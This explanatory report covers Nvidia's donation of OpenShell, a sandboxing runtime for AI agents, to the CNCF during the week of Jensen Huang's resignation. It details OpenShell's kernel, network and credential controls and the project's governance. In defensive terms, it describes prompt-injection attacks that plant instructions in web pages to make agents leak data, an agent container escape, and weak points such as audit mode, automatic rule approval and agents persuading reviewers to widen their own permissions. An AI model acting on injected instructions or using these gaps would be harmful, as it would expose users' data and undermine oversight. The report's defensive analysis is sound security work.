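# Nvidia's OpenShell donation and the resignation of Jensen Huang, November 2026

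## What Nvidia announced and what happened that week

In November 2026 Nvidia, the American company whose chips train and run much of the world's AI, gave OpenShell to a non-profit foundation. OpenShell is free software for restricting what AI agents can do. The same week Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and had led it ever since, resigned as chief executive. *The Jensen Huang controversy overshadowed a major open source announcement at Nvidia* (Kelly, 2026) appeared on the trade news site ITPro on 13 November. Kelly reported that Nvidia had made a series of commitments to open-source software at an industry conference, including the gift of OpenShell, and that the news about Huang had overshadowed them.

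Kelly reports that Huang resigned following claims of affairs with a Chinese "intelligence asset" and with a company executive. *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026) notes that Huang had by then admitted to one affair. The suspicion of spying remains an allegation. Kelly also quotes Amanda Brock, head of the British open-technology body OpenUK, who thinks Huang's exit overshadowed the donation.

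OpenShell may matter even to people with no interest in Nvidia. Companies now let AI agents run commands and open files on real systems, and software like OpenShell can limit the damage when an agent goes wrong.

Nvidia announced on Tuesday 10 November that it was contributing OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF). The blog post, *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* by Warren Barkley (2026), also gave news of several other tools for running AI in data centres. CNCF (2026) published its own welcome within seconds of Barkley's post, so the two organisations had evidently prepared the release together. At the same time, CNCF (2026) listed OpenShell among its new projects in a longer announcement about the foundation's growth.

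Barkley also said that hundreds of organisations had put OpenShell to use and that the project had received tens of thousands of contributions in less than a year. These are Nvidia's own figures, and Barkley does not name the organisations or explain what counts as a contribution. "Put to use" could mean anything from an afternoon's trial to a system that a bank relies on. The figures suggest a good deal of interest in OpenShell, but they don't show how many organisations depend on it.

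### Agents, runtimes and foundations

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task by itself, with tools such as files, web services and a shell (a window for typing commands to a computer). If an online shop's checkout page stops working, a chatbot can suggest likely causes, but an agent can also open the shop's code, run the tests, install a missing component and change the faulty line, and the owner may see only the result.

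This is useful and risky for the same reason. *OpenShell on Kubernetes* (2026), a CNCF guide for engineers, points out that agents often act on text they pulled from the internet a minute earlier. Anyone can write a web page, and the page can include an instruction, such as to send the shop's customer list to a certain address. A model that reads the page may treat the instruction as part of its task. If the agent has access to the customer list, nothing in the model itself guarantees that the agent won't send it.

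A runtime is software that runs another program and controls what that program can reach. A web browser is a familiar example. A video-call site runs inside the browser, which blocks access to the camera until the user agrees. OpenShell does a comparable job for agents, using a policy that lists the files, programs and network addresses an agent may use.

OpenShell was already open source when Nvidia launched it earlier in 2026, so anyone could read, use, change and share its code under a public licence. The donation changed who governs the project but did not make any secret code public.

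Kubernetes is open-source software that starts, places and restarts programs across many computers. When a concert goes on sale, a ticket seller may need fifty copies of its booking program where it needed two the day before. Kubernetes starts the extra copies, finds machines with room for them and replaces any copy whose machine fails. Google engineers began the project, and version 1.0 came out in 2015. Companies that offer AI models to the public have much the same problem with far more expensive machines, which is why a chip maker is interested in Kubernetes. Barkley, speaking as a supplier, calls it "the foundation for AI".

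The Linux Foundation is a non-profit organisation that supports open-source projects with legal services, shared administration and rules for making decisions. It is named after Linux, the operating system that Android phones and most web servers run on. Many competing companies write parts of Linux, because each needs it to work and none could easily maintain it alone. The foundation has more than a thousand member companies.

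The CNCF is the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts Kubernetes and related projects. "Cloud native" means software designed from the start to run across many computers in data centres, as the ticket seller's booking program does. The CNCF began with Kubernetes in 2015 and now counts 231 projects. Brock speaks of a donation to the Linux Foundation and Barkley of a donation to the CNCF, and both are right because the CNCF belongs to the Linux Foundation.

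The CNCF sorts its active projects by maturity into Sandbox, Incubating and Graduated. OpenShell has entered at the Sandbox level, which the CNCF reserves for experimental projects "not yet widely tested in production". This label is unrelated to the engineering term "sandbox", which means a closed environment where a program can run without touching anything outside. OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox of this second kind.

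### The dates

- **29 October:** The New York Times publishes its first report of a suspected Chinese spying effort involving Huang, according to ABC News' *Nvidia denies report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026).
- **10 November:** Barkley announces the donation of OpenShell, and Nvidia's independent directors issue a statement on their investigation.
- **12 November:** Nvidia announces Huang's resignation.
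- **13 November:** ITPro publishes Kelly's report.
- **17 November:** The date that Nvidia had set for its quarterly results.
- **23 November:** Nvidia's board reinstates Huang.

*How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang got entangled in a China chip and spy scandal* (2026), a Reuters chronology published by BNN Bloomberg, records an October 2025 Times article about Huang and the woman socialising. The Times report of 29 October 2026 added the suspicion of spying.

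Nvidia's directors announced their investigation on Sunday 8 November and named the lawyers who would conduct it on Tuesday. Nvidia announced the OpenShell donation that same Tuesday. Huang resigned on Thursday, the last day of the conference. Nvidia's notice gives no reason for the resignation. ABC News' *Timeline of the stunning fall of powerful Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) places it amid investigations by federal authorities and by the board.

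The results date was unrelated to these events. On 28 October, a day before the Times report, Nvidia had already called the meeting with investors, and the notice of Huang's resignation only confirmed the date.

Kelly's report treats Huang's departure as final, as everyone had reason to on 13 November, but Huang was away for only eleven days. The board voted unanimously for the return, and the directors' investigation continues. By 2 December Huang was back on an Nvidia stage between hearings (Digital Journal, *Between hearings, Huang makes return to Nvidia stage*, 2026). Any account that presents the donation as the act of a company losing its founder for good now needs correcting.

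### Two errors in the ITPro report

Nvidia donated OpenShell at the North American edition of KubeCon + CloudNativeCon (KubeCon), the CNCF's main conference, in Salt Lake City. CNCF's *Schedule* (2026) gives the dates as 9–12 November, with session times in Mountain Standard Time and badge collection at the city's Salt Palace. Kelly mistakenly places the announcement at "KubeCon 2026 in London".

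The other error is more serious because it concerns the software's purpose. Kelly calls OpenShell an "agentic orchestration runtime". It is a runtime for agents, but engineers generally use "orchestration" for the kind of work Kubernetes does, which is to start programs, choose machines for them and restart them after a crash. Barkley describes OpenShell as a runtime "for securing and governing autonomous agents". Nvidia adds on its product page that OpenShell denies access by default and grants permissions according to the task.

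A company might use forty agents to check its suppliers' invoices overnight. Orchestration software would assign the agents to the company's machines and replace any agents that crashed. OpenShell would keep each agent out of the payroll folder, whichever machine it ran on. A company could do either job without the other. Orchestrated agents with no restrictions could still leak the payroll, and an agent running alone on a laptop may well need restrictions even though it needs no orchestration.

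Kelly's wording has some basis. OpenShell creates and manages the sandboxes in which agents run, and in another blog post Nvidia calls it a runtime for "developing, deploying and governing" agents. Deploying a program is similar to orchestrating it, and a journalist on a deadline could easily merge the two. Barkley, however, treats them separately in the announcement. After describing OpenShell, Barkley discusses the problem of running agents in large numbers, and for that points to Agent Substrate, a Google-led project that has also joined the CNCF Sandbox and could fairly be described as "orchestration".

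The CNCF published its guide to running OpenShell on Kubernetes the day after the donation. Nvidia and Google are also working to connect OpenShell with Agent Substrate, so that Agent Substrate runs the agents and OpenShell restricts them. The ITPro label might mislead readers into thinking that Nvidia had donated a tool for putting more agents to work, or a competitor to Kubernetes.

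## How OpenShell restricts an AI agent

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads. Stevens (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks drive Red Hat and Nvidia's OpenShell*, says the two companies developed the software because of such attacks. An agent can also do damage without an attacker if the model makes a mistake, for example by deleting the wrong folder. Red Hat, which sells business versions of Linux and Kubernetes, has begun to build OpenShell into its products.

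The simplest defence is to put a rule such as "never send customer data outside the company" at the top of the agent's instructions. A good model will usually comply, but the attacker's web page also reaches the model as text, and the model may follow that instead. Red Hat makes the same objection to model-level safety filters, which it says "can be reasoned around by the same model they're protecting against".

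Companies have run ordinary programs under tight permissions for decades. Programmers know in advance that a payroll program needs the payroll database, so an administrator can deny it everything else. An agent chooses its steps while it works, so nobody can list beforehand everything it will need. Nvidia (2026) writes on its engineering blog that the risk grows over a long task, because an agent may download code, build new tools and request more privileges.

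OpenShell restricts the environment around the model without changing the model. A misled agent may still issue a command that would send out a customer list, but the command fails unless the policy allows it.

### From a command to a running agent

Nvidia's *How OpenShell Works* describes the mid-2026 design as having three main parts. Developers type instructions such as "create a sandbox" into the command-line client. The gateway stores policies and credentials and keeps track of the sandboxes, and one gateway can manage many of them. Each sandbox has its own supervisor, which enforces the policy on one agent.

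Suppose a developer wants an agent to repair an online shop's checkout page. The developer types the command to create a sandbox and names a policy file. Nvidia's *About Gateways and Sandboxes* explains that a developer who names none gets a default policy, which Nvidia wrote for common tasks. If no gateway is running yet, the client starts one on the developer's own computer. The gateway then has another program create the sandbox. On a laptop this is often Docker, which packs a program and the files it needs into a container and runs it apart from everything else. In a data centre it is more likely to be Kubernetes.

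In the mid-2026 design, the supervisor ran inside the sandbox and started the agent itself. In the design Nvidia described in October, the supervisor runs outside the sandbox, and a separate component, the sandbox runtime, stays inside to prepare and start the agent. The change seems sensible because the supervisor handles real passwords, which the old design kept close to an agent that might break its restrictions.

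Nvidia's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the current manual for operators, gives the order in which a sandbox on Linux starts:

1. Docker, Kubernetes or whatever hosts the sandbox sets up the outer boundary and a user account without administrator rights.
2. The sandbox runtime checks that the account really has no special rights and that the operating system supports the restrictions to come. If either check fails, it refuses to start.
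3. The runtime blocks a first group of dangerous operations and creates the launcher that will start the agent.
4. The supervisor verifies the boundary and allows the launch.
5. The launcher starts a new process, which switches off crash dumps. These are copies of a program's memory that the system may save after a crash, and they can contain secrets.
6. The process applies the restrictions on files.
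7. The process applies the last filters and only then runs the agent.

None of the agent's code runs before the seventh step. Programs that the agent later writes or launches stay under the same controls, as Nvidia notes on its product page, so writing a script doesn't let an agent do anything it can't do directly.

### What can change while the agent runs

A policy is a plain text file with separate sections for files, the agent's user account and the network. OpenShell sets some restrictions once, when it creates the sandbox, and lets the operator adjust others while the agent works.

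| Layer | What it restricts | Can it change while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The user account and rights the agent has | No |
| Files | The folders it can read or change | No |
| System calls | The operations it can request from the operating system | No, and the operator can't configure it |
| Network | The addresses each program can reach, and what it can request there | Yes |
| Credentials | The services at which a password or key works | Yes |
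| Model access | The AI models the agent can use | Yes |

To change a fixed layer, an operator has to destroy the sandbox and create a new one, largely because a running program on Linux can add restrictions of this kind to itself but can't remove them. This is desirable when the program is an agent. The supervisor checks each network connection as it happens, however, so a new network rule can apply from the next connection onward without a restart.

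### Rights, files and system calls

A program can't open a file or a network connection by itself. It has to send a request, called a system call, to the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. A check in the kernel therefore applies to every program in the sandbox, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The user account is the simplest layer. OpenShell runs the agent under an account with no administrator rights and rejects any policy that specifies root, the Linux administrator account. The agent also can't gain administrator rights with sudo, the usual command for doing so.

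OpenShell restricts file access with Landlock, a Linux kernel feature that limits which folders a program can open. The policy has one list of folders the agent can only read and another of folders it can also change. The agent can't open any folder that isn't listed. By default, it can read the system folders and write only in its working folder and a folder for temporary files. The agent repairing the checkout page could edit the shop's code in its working folder. If it followed instructions on a web page to fetch the developer's login keys from an unlisted folder, the kernel would block it.

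Nvidia has tightened this layer. According to Nvidia's *Policy Schema Reference*, written in April, a sandbox on a machine without Landlock would print a warning and start with no Landlock restrictions, unless the operator had chosen a stricter setting that made it fail. The current version always applies a basic set of Landlock restrictions, which require Linux 6.2 or an equivalent, and won't start without them. The operator's own file rules still default to the lenient setting, so OpenShell may skip a rule that it can't apply and report the problem as a serious finding. That default is convenient when a listed folder doesn't exist, but a bank would presumably want the strict setting.

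Seccomp, another feature of the Linux kernel, filters system calls. OpenShell uses it to block calls that a coding agent rarely needs and that attackers find useful, such as those for attaching disks, reading another program's memory or loading new code into the kernel. Operators can't unblock these calls.

### Addresses and requests

The network layer is the most elaborate because most useful agents need some internet access and most leaks would go out over the network.

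OpenShell first restricts the agent's network access. The June edition of Nvidia's operators' manual describes a sandbox in a network namespace, a Linux feature that gives a group of programs their own private view of the network. The sandbox's only connection out leads to a proxy, which checks the programs' traffic against the policy before passing it on. A program that ignores the proxy has nothing else to connect to. In the current version, how the network is restricted depends on the host. Docker sandboxes have no network, only a private channel to the supervisor. On Kubernetes, the restriction works only if the cluster's own network software enforces it, and Nvidia tells operators to verify that it does.

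The proxy denies every connection that the policy does not list. A rule names an address, a port (a number that identifies a service at that address) and the programs that may connect, and a connection has to match all three. A company could let npm, the usual tool for installing JavaScript components, reach the site that stores them but block a script the agent had just written. OpenShell also takes a digital fingerprint of each listed program when it first runs. If someone later replaces the file with another program of the same name, the fingerprint won't match and the proxy will refuse the connection.

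The proxy may still block a hostname that the policy allows. It looks up the hostname's IP address and, by default, refuses internal company addresses not declared in the policy. It blocks some addresses whatever the policy contains, including the one cloud providers use to give credentials to the machines they host.

These controls decide whether an agent can reach a service, but many services allow both harmless and harmful actions at the same address. For example, programs use GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, through api.github.com. An agent can read a bug report or delete a project there. Blocking the address prevents both actions, while allowing it lets the agent do whatever its GitHub account permits.

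OpenShell can look inside an agent's connection and restrict web requests by method and path. The path identifies the item, and the method is the type of action, such as GET for reading, PUT or POST for writing, and DELETE for deleting. Nvidia's "read-only" setting allows GET and two similar methods. "Read-write" adds the writing methods but not DELETE, and "full" allows everything. An operator can instead write rules for particular methods and paths, for example to let an agent change one folder of one project and only read the rest.

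Web traffic is normally encrypted, so a simple proxy can't read it. For each sandbox, OpenShell creates a certificate authority, which certifies the identity of websites, and makes the programs inside trust it. The proxy can then decrypt a request, read its method and path, and forward it over a new encrypted connection. Companies have long inspected their employees' web traffic in much the same way.

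A request's HTTP method does not always show what the request does. Some services use GraphQL, a query language in which a request to read and a request to delete can both arrive as a POST to the same path, so OpenShell has to read the body to find out which operation the request contains. The operator has to declare the type of service in the policy. If that field is missing, OpenShell applies no rules to individual requests and allows any method.

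When an operator sets rules for individual requests, OpenShell defaults to "audit" mode, in which the proxy records violations but lets them through. Only the "enforce" setting blocks them. Nvidia recommends starting with audit to find out whether the rules fit the agent's real work, then switching to enforce. Until the operator switches, a "read-only" rule for GitHub will not stop the agent from deleting things there, and the proxy will only record the deletions.

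### Passwords, keys and AI models

Agents often need credentials. To submit a change on GitHub, an agent needs a token, a long string of characters that works like a password. If the token is stored in the sandbox, a prompt injection can make the agent reveal it.

OpenShell gives the agent a placeholder instead of the real token. The agent puts the placeholder in its request, and the supervisor replaces it with the real token on the way out if the policy allows the connection and the token belongs to that service. The placeholder doesn't work anywhere else. The operator can withdraw or replace a credential while the agent runs. An agent can still misuse a token it never sees. If the policy lets the agent delete projects on GitHub, the supervisor will attach the real token to the request to delete one.

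Access to AI models needs the same kind of protection, because an agent usually reaches its model over the internet with a key that its owner pays for. In the mid-2026 design, the agent sends its questions to inference.local, an address that exists only inside the sandbox. (Inference means running a trained model to get an answer.) The supervisor intercepts each question, adds the key and forwards the question to the model the operator has chosen. Red Hat's instructions for running Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, use this address and set the key to "unused". An operator could switch from an outside company's model to one on the operator's own machines without changing the agent, which matters if the questions contain confidential code.

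In June Nvidia listed inference as one of OpenShell's four protection layers, but its newer documentation lists "provider credentials" instead. In the newer design, an agent contacts the model company's normal address with a placeholder for the key, as it would contact GitHub. A sandbox can't access any model until the operator attaches a provider and the policy allows the connection. The agent doesn't receive the real key in either design.

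### An agent requests access to GitHub

Nvidia's *Use Policy Advisor* describes how a refused request can be approved. OpenShell's policy advisor lets an agent propose changes to its own network rules. It is off by default, although operators can still see blocked addresses and approve them themselves. In Nvidia's example, an agent has to update a page of OpenShell's documentation on GitHub.

The agent runs gh, GitHub's command-line tool, which tries to contact api.github.com. The policy has no rule for that address, so the proxy refuses the connection. An ordinary program would get a bare error, which might make an agent waste a lot of time guessing at the cause. OpenShell instead returns a structured refusal with labelled fields for the address, port and program, a field that marks the rule as missing, and directions for submitting a proposal.

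The agent then reads a short guide that OpenShell has placed in the sandbox, checks the current policy, and submits a proposal to policy.local, another address that exists only inside the sandbox. In Nvidia's example, the proposed rule lets only the program gh send PUT requests to api.github.com, and only for files in one project's documentation folder. The rule doesn't cover reading or deleting, and it sets the mode to "enforce".

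The gateway stores the proposal, and a developer reviews the rule and the agent's stated reason from outside the sandbox. Nvidia tells developers to judge the rule and treat the reason as background, which is good advice because a misled agent can give a convincing reason. If the rule is too broad, the developer can reject it with a comment such as "Scope this to docs/ paths only", and the agent can submit a narrower one. If the developer approves, OpenShell loads the new policy without a restart and the agent tries again.

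A developer's approval of an address lasts as long as the sandbox, unless someone removes the rule. If a developer allows an address for a single task on Monday, the agent can still reach it from the same sandbox on Friday. Over a few weeks, the policy could come to allow many more addresses than the agent still needs.

A person had to approve every proposal when Nvidia documented the feature in May. Red Hat has since described an automatic mode for low-risk changes. It relies on the policy prover, a program that uses formal logic to work out what a policy would permit. Red Hat lists four tests:

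- Would the rule let the agent reach the cloud provider's credential service or similar special addresses?
- Would it open a connection that OpenShell can't inspect to a service for which the agent has credentials?
- Would it let a program use credentials at a destination that the program could not reach before?
- Would it add a new method, such as PUT, at a service where the program already uses credentials?

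If the answer to all four is no and the prover raises no other security note, OpenShell applies the rule with no human involved.

The documentation example would probably fail, because gh needs a token to change a file on GitHub. If gh could not reach GitHub before, the new rule would let it use credentials at a new destination. If gh could already read from GitHub with the token, PUT would be a new method there. Either way, a developer would have to decide, which seems right for a change to a public project. A rule for reading a public website without a login would be more likely to pass.

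The tests mainly cover credentials and special addresses, not confidential files. A company that mainly fears a source code leak may therefore prefer to have a person review every new address, with the prover as an aid. Nvidia presents the prover partly as a source of evidence for reviewers. It can show that a policy stays within a limit the organisation has set, or produce a specific action that would exceed that limit.

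### What the log records

OpenShell logs each step. In the GitHub example, the log would contain the refused request, the proposal, the approval or rejection, the loading of the new policy and the successful request. An entry for a network connection gives the program, the destination, the decision and any policy that allowed it. In Red Hat's sample, one entry shows that Claude Code tried to reach github.com but no policy allowed it. The next shows that curl, a common download tool, reached the same address under a rule in the sandbox's policy.

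An automatic approval also leaves a log entry, marked to show that no person made the decision. Red Hat says this keeps the governance trail intact. The entry lets an investigator reconstruct what happened, but it is weaker oversight than having a person review the decision. Red Hat also cites the human-oversight article of the EU's AI Act as a reason for customers to want such logs. A company concerned about that article should think carefully before turning on automatic approval.

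The entries follow the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, a common format for security records, so that a company can feed them into its existing monitoring software. According to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*, an entry in a directory of security products, OpenShell version 0.1.7 of 3 November switched to a newer edition of the format and broke setups that could read only older ones.

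### Whether a model can argue with the kernel

Red Hat's main claim is that companies need limits enforced by the operating system, which the model "cannot negotiate with". When an agent tries to open a file, Landlock checks the file's location against a list. The agent's reasons don't affect the result, so a clever prompt injection works no better than a clumsy one. Red Hat says that banks and telephone companies want to prove to auditors that an agent could not have opened a particular record. They can prove this with a correct kernel rule, but not with a filter that catches 99% of bad requests.

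The claim fits some layers of OpenShell better than others. The kernel enforces the limits on files and system calls and helps to block network access. But the supervisor's proxy, an ordinary program, decides which connections and requests go out. It also applies fixed rules, and arguments have no effect on it, but the rules can change during the task at the agent's suggestion. Later in the same article, Red Hat writes that "the policy advisor handles the negotiation" over network access. The agent can therefore negotiate after all, often with a busy developer who has a queue of proposals to review, and mistakes seem more likely in that review than in the kernel.

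Kernels do contain errors, though. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, and its developers fix security flaws in it all the time. Containers on one machine share that machine's kernel, so a serious flaw could defeat several of OpenShell's layers at once. Red Hat cites a recent, widely reported agent escape as evidence that containers alone are not enough. OpenShell can also run an agent in a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. On Kubernetes, an optional safeguard would leave an escaped program with a powerless account on the host machine. It is off by default, and Nvidia has not verified that it works with the component that gives containers access to Nvidia's graphics chips. For larger installations, Nvidia's October design adds monitoring on a separate processor, which Nvidia says can quarantine an agent within milliseconds.

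Policies are easier to get wrong than kernels because every customer writes new ones. OpenShell catches some mistakes, such as a policy that would make the whole disk writable, but it cannot detect that an operator typed the name of the wrong project. Even Red Hat, which packages the software, misjudged what the default policy permits, so customers surely will too. Its article describes an agent that follows a malicious instruction to read /etc/passwd, the file in which Linux lists user accounts, and hits a "kernel-level wall". But the agent can read the /etc folder by default. Little would be lost, since the sandbox has its own copy of the file and modern Linux keeps no passwords in it.

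The larger difficulty is that an agent can do harm within the rules. Nvidia correctly warns in its manual for operators that "Each allowed endpoint is a potential data exfiltration path", meaning that data could be taken without permission through any address the agent is allowed to reach. Nvidia was less careful in an early blog post, where it wrote that an agent can't override policies or leak credentials or private data, "even if compromised". It conceded later in the post that data can leave where the policy explicitly allows it, but nearly every useful policy allows some data to leave.

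An agent can also do harm without leaking anything. If it is allowed to edit the shop's checkout page, it could introduce an error that charges customers twice, and OpenShell would allow the edit because the file is in the working folder. Only someone who read or tested the code would notice. Red Hat accepts that "no single control is sufficient" and places OpenShell alongside content filters and tests in which engineers attack their own agents.

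### How finished OpenShell is

Nvidia created OpenShell's public code repository on 24 February 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, and released the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. A month later, 3,768 GitHub users had bookmarked the repository. Nvidia described OpenShell as an "early preview" in mid-2026. In its introduction to the code, in a copy saved in August, Nvidia called OpenShell "alpha software" for one developer with one gateway and told users to expect rough edges.

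By November, Nvidia was advertising OpenShell for "fleets" of agents and had put the 0.1 series on a schedule of stable releases. But the software still seems unfinished. Agent Security Index reports that until version 0.1.6, on 27 October, a gateway could start even if the operator had not set up a way to authenticate users. The gateway holds the policies and credentials for every sandbox, so this was a rather basic protection to add two weeks before the donation.

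Red Hat offers OpenShell as a Developer Preview in OpenShift AI 3.5, its platform for running AI systems, and plans to move it to a "Tech Preview" in version 3.6. Red Hat's guide installs OpenShell 0.0.85, which predates the 0.1 series and has an older design than the one in Nvidia's current manual. LeMagIT's *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026), a French trade press report, welcomes Nvidia's use of familiar components but judges that the cost and the effort of managing the system look considerable.

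The performance figures Nvidia cites come from Nvidia and a business partner, and they measure speed. CoreWeave, a company that rents out computers with Nvidia chips, found that sandboxes started more than three times as fast on Nvidia's Vera processor as on a leading competitor's, and that agents completed their work cycles 1.8 times as fast. One rack of the Vera machines could hold more than 11,000 agent environments at a time. These figures may help a company choose processors, but they don't measure what a security team would want to know, which is how often OpenShell stops a hijacked agent and how often it obstructs one that hasn't been hijacked.

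## What giving OpenShell to a foundation changes

OpenShell's Apache 2.0 licence already let anyone copy, change and sell the software, as long as they passed on the licence and marked the files they had changed. The licence also covers any patents that contributors hold on the code they wrote. A hosting company could have modified OpenShell in March and rented it out without paying Nvidia.

But the company couldn't have sold its version as "OpenShell", because Apache 2.0 gives no rights to a product's name. It also had no say in the official version, which most people download. If Nvidia rejected a change, the company could put it in its own copy, called a fork, but would then have to add every later security fix itself.

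An owner can also put future versions under a stricter licence, although versions it has already released keep their old one. HashiCorp did this in 2023 with Terraform, a popular tool for setting up cloud computers. The new licence barred rivals from using later versions in competing products. The rivals continued developing the last open version, but they had to find their own developers and give their version a new name, OpenTofu.

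| Power over OpenShell | Before the donation | Under the CNCF's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Copy, change and sell the code | Anyone | Anyone |
| Accept changes into the official version | Nvidia | The project's maintainers |
| Choose the licence of new official versions | Nvidia | The project, within the CNCF's licensing policy |
| Control the name | Nvidia | The Linux Foundation |

Maintainers are the people with permission to accept changes. They can be Nvidia employees, so the donation may change less about the official version than the table suggests.

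### From application to transfer

A company that wants to give a project to the CNCF fills in a public application, which includes a list of maintainers, a guide for contributors and a code of conduct. The company also has to agree to follow the CNCF's intellectual property policy and to donate all the project's trademarks and accounts if the foundation accepts the project.

The Technical Oversight Committee, a group of engineers who set the CNCF's technical direction, then votes. Projects once also needed a recommendation from one of the foundation's special interest groups and a sponsor on the committee. CNCF (2020) announced that a vote would replace both requirements, and that owners would use the new form to explain how their project fitted in with other cloud software. The foundation wanted entry to be simple, so acceptance is fairly weak evidence of a project's quality.

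The process can also be quick. Google gave the CNCF a comparable project, gVisor, a few weeks before the OpenShell donation. gVisor isolates programs by giving them an imitation of the Linux kernel in place of the real one, and it has had the same licence as OpenShell since 2018. According to *gVisor is being donated to CNCF* (Perot and Chen, 2026), Google applied on 7 September, and the CNCF reviewed the application on 22 September and accepted it on 28 September.

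Most of the transfer happens after the vote. When the CNCF accepted OVN-Kubernetes, a networking project, in 2024, the engineers had a month to complete a list of further steps, according to Red Hat's *Onboard OVNK as a CNCF Sandbox Project*. Google expects moving gVisor's code out of its own GitHub account to take months.

Nvidia seems to be ahead of Google in moving the code out of its own GitHub account. Barkley already links to a separate account called ai-openshell. Nvidia's name will probably remain in some places for longer. Red Hat's installation guide, written for an older version, uses a download address that contains Nvidia's name, and other companies' scripts presumably do too.

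Barkley doesn't mention the trademark in the post and still calls the software "NVIDIA OpenShell". If Nvidia accepted the standard terms, it has agreed to give up the name. The trademark matters because an incomplete transfer has caused trouble for the CNCF before. NATS, a system for passing messages between programs, joined the foundation in 2018, but Synadia, the company behind it, kept the registered trademark. In 2025 Synadia tried to take back the project's web domain and code repository and planned a more restrictive licence. After a public dispute, it agreed to transfer the trademark and leave NATS with the CNCF as open-source software.

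### Who will run the project

A project with one owner doesn't need many written rules, because the owner decides. GitHub's *Minimum Viable Governance* (2021) explains that when several organisations are involved, the maintainers have to agree on how to make decisions, how to add new maintainers and who owns the trademark. GitHub warns that volunteers tend to put this off until there is a quarrel, while large companies bring in lawyers who may negotiate for months.

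The rules for becoming a maintainer are especially important to outsiders. Anyone can propose a change to OpenShell, but a maintainer has to accept it. Open Source Guides' *Understanding governance for your growing project* recommends writing down how people can become maintainers, partly so that contributors don't see the maintainers as a clique. An engineer at a bank is more likely to spend a year improving OpenShell if good work can earn them a vote.

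Users will have less control over OpenShell than Kelly suggests by saying that "the community and organizations using it" will now govern it. Barkley promises control to "the organizations building it into their products", which means suppliers such as Red Hat more than the customers who run the software. Even a supplier will normally need an employee among the maintainers to have much influence. The CNCF doesn't give organizations without a maintainer another way to influence the project, since its governing board deals with budgets and marketing and its technical committee oversees more than two hundred projects.

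Barkley doesn't name OpenShell's maintainers or say how many of them work for Nvidia. Nvidia probably still employs most of them, because it started the project only nine months ago and wrote the early versions. Red Hat's engineers have also worked on OpenShell, but we can't tell from that how many of them can accept changes.

Google was more specific about gVisor. Perot and Chen name three companies that have committed to supplying long-term maintainers: the Chinese payments group Ant Group and two smaller software firms, Modal and Tines. They also give a schedule for sharing control:

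- **Within weeks:** Google gives outside maintainers permission to accept changes, and its internal tests stop blocking other people's proposals.
- **Within months:** The project adopts voting by organisation, so that Google can't decide questions of governance alone.

A similar schedule from Nvidia would be more informative than the general promise of community control. The internal tests are also a useful warning. Anyone could read and copy gVisor's code for eight years, but a test system inside Google could still hold up an outsider's change.

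### What the CNCF's levels mean

The definitions below combine the short descriptions of the three levels that the CNCF gives on its website with those of its technical committee.

| Level | What the CNCF expects |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | An early, experimental project that few organisations have tested in production |
| Incubating | A proven idea, successful use in production by a small number of organisations, and a healthy group of contributors |
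| Graduated | Stable software ready for production, with wide adoption, mature governance and thousands of contributors |

"In production" means in real use, where a failure would affect customers or staff. The CNCF has also long required projects to have an outside security review and maintainers from at least two organisations before they graduate. If OpenShell met both requirements, a cautious buyer would have much of the information they want about it, but a project can enter the Sandbox without meeting either.

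The CNCF requires projects in the Sandbox, its entry level, to follow its legal policies and code of conduct, which it says removes possible legal obstacles for companies that want to use or contribute to them. A company's lawyers may therefore find OpenShell easier to approve than they did in October, but the company's security team still has to do its own tests. Sandbox projects also get some of the foundation's services, though fewer than projects at higher levels.

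A project can take a long time to reach graduation, the CNCF's top level. On the day OpenShell entered the Sandbox, the CNCF announced that KubeVirt, which runs virtual machines on Kubernetes, had graduated. Deutsch (2026) reports in *KubeVirt’s CNCF graduation recognizes a decade of community work* that KubeVirt's developers made their first commits (recorded sets of changes to the code) ten years earlier. OpenShell may well move faster because many companies want to control their agents, but most of what a project needs to graduate takes years to build up.

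The committee can also remove a project, apparently even one with many users. OpenEBS, which provides storage for Kubernetes, entered the Sandbox in 2019, and the committee voted to archive it in February 2024. Its developers then reorganised it and applied to return, reporting more than 25,000 new installations a month.

A low level doesn't prove that few people use a project, either. Podman, Red Hat's tool for running containers, was already popular when Red Hat submitted it at the Sandbox level, because the company wanted more outside contributors and maintainers. Nvidia may have had the same reason, so OpenShell's level neither confirms nor refutes Nvidia's reports about its use.

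### Nvidia's adoption figures

The press strengthened Barkley's loose claim that hundreds of organisations had "put OpenShell to use". Sugue (2026), in *Nvidia donates OpenShell to CNCF as it backs agent scale*, attributes the figure to Nvidia but writes that hundreds of organisations "are already using" the software. An organisation that tested OpenShell for a week in April and then deleted it would fit Barkley's wording but not Sugue's.

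The "tens of thousands of contributions" are easier to check, at least roughly. A copy of Nvidia's code from May contains 425 commits. GitHub numbers bug reports, requests and proposed changes in a single sequence, which had reached about 2,000 by late June, according to a copy of Nvidia's issue list. At the same pace, it would have reached somewhat more than 4,000 by the time of the donation.

The project may have grown much faster after June, especially once Red Hat and others became involved, but Nvidia probably reached tens of thousands by also counting smaller actions, such as comments and reviews. This is a common and legitimate way to measure open-source activity, though the number of improvements to the code is probably lower.

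AI agents make the count harder to interpret. Nvidia expects contributors to use agents and supplies instructions for them. The issue list has a label for reports submitted without an agent's diagnosis. One engineer with several agents can produce many reports and proposed changes in a week, so the total may be a poor measure of how many people care about the project.

A count of contributors by employer would be far more useful than a total. If Nvidia staff wrote 80% of the accepted changes, OpenShell would be an Nvidia product with outside helpers, however many people contributed. If they wrote 40%, the project could probably survive Nvidia's departure.

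### Does neutral ownership attract rivals?

The usual argument for a donation is that companies don't like to depend on a competitor's software. A cloud provider that builds OpenShell into its service might worry that Nvidia will later change the licence, favour its own products or reject the provider's changes. If a foundation controls the name and the rules, the provider risks less by investing in the project.

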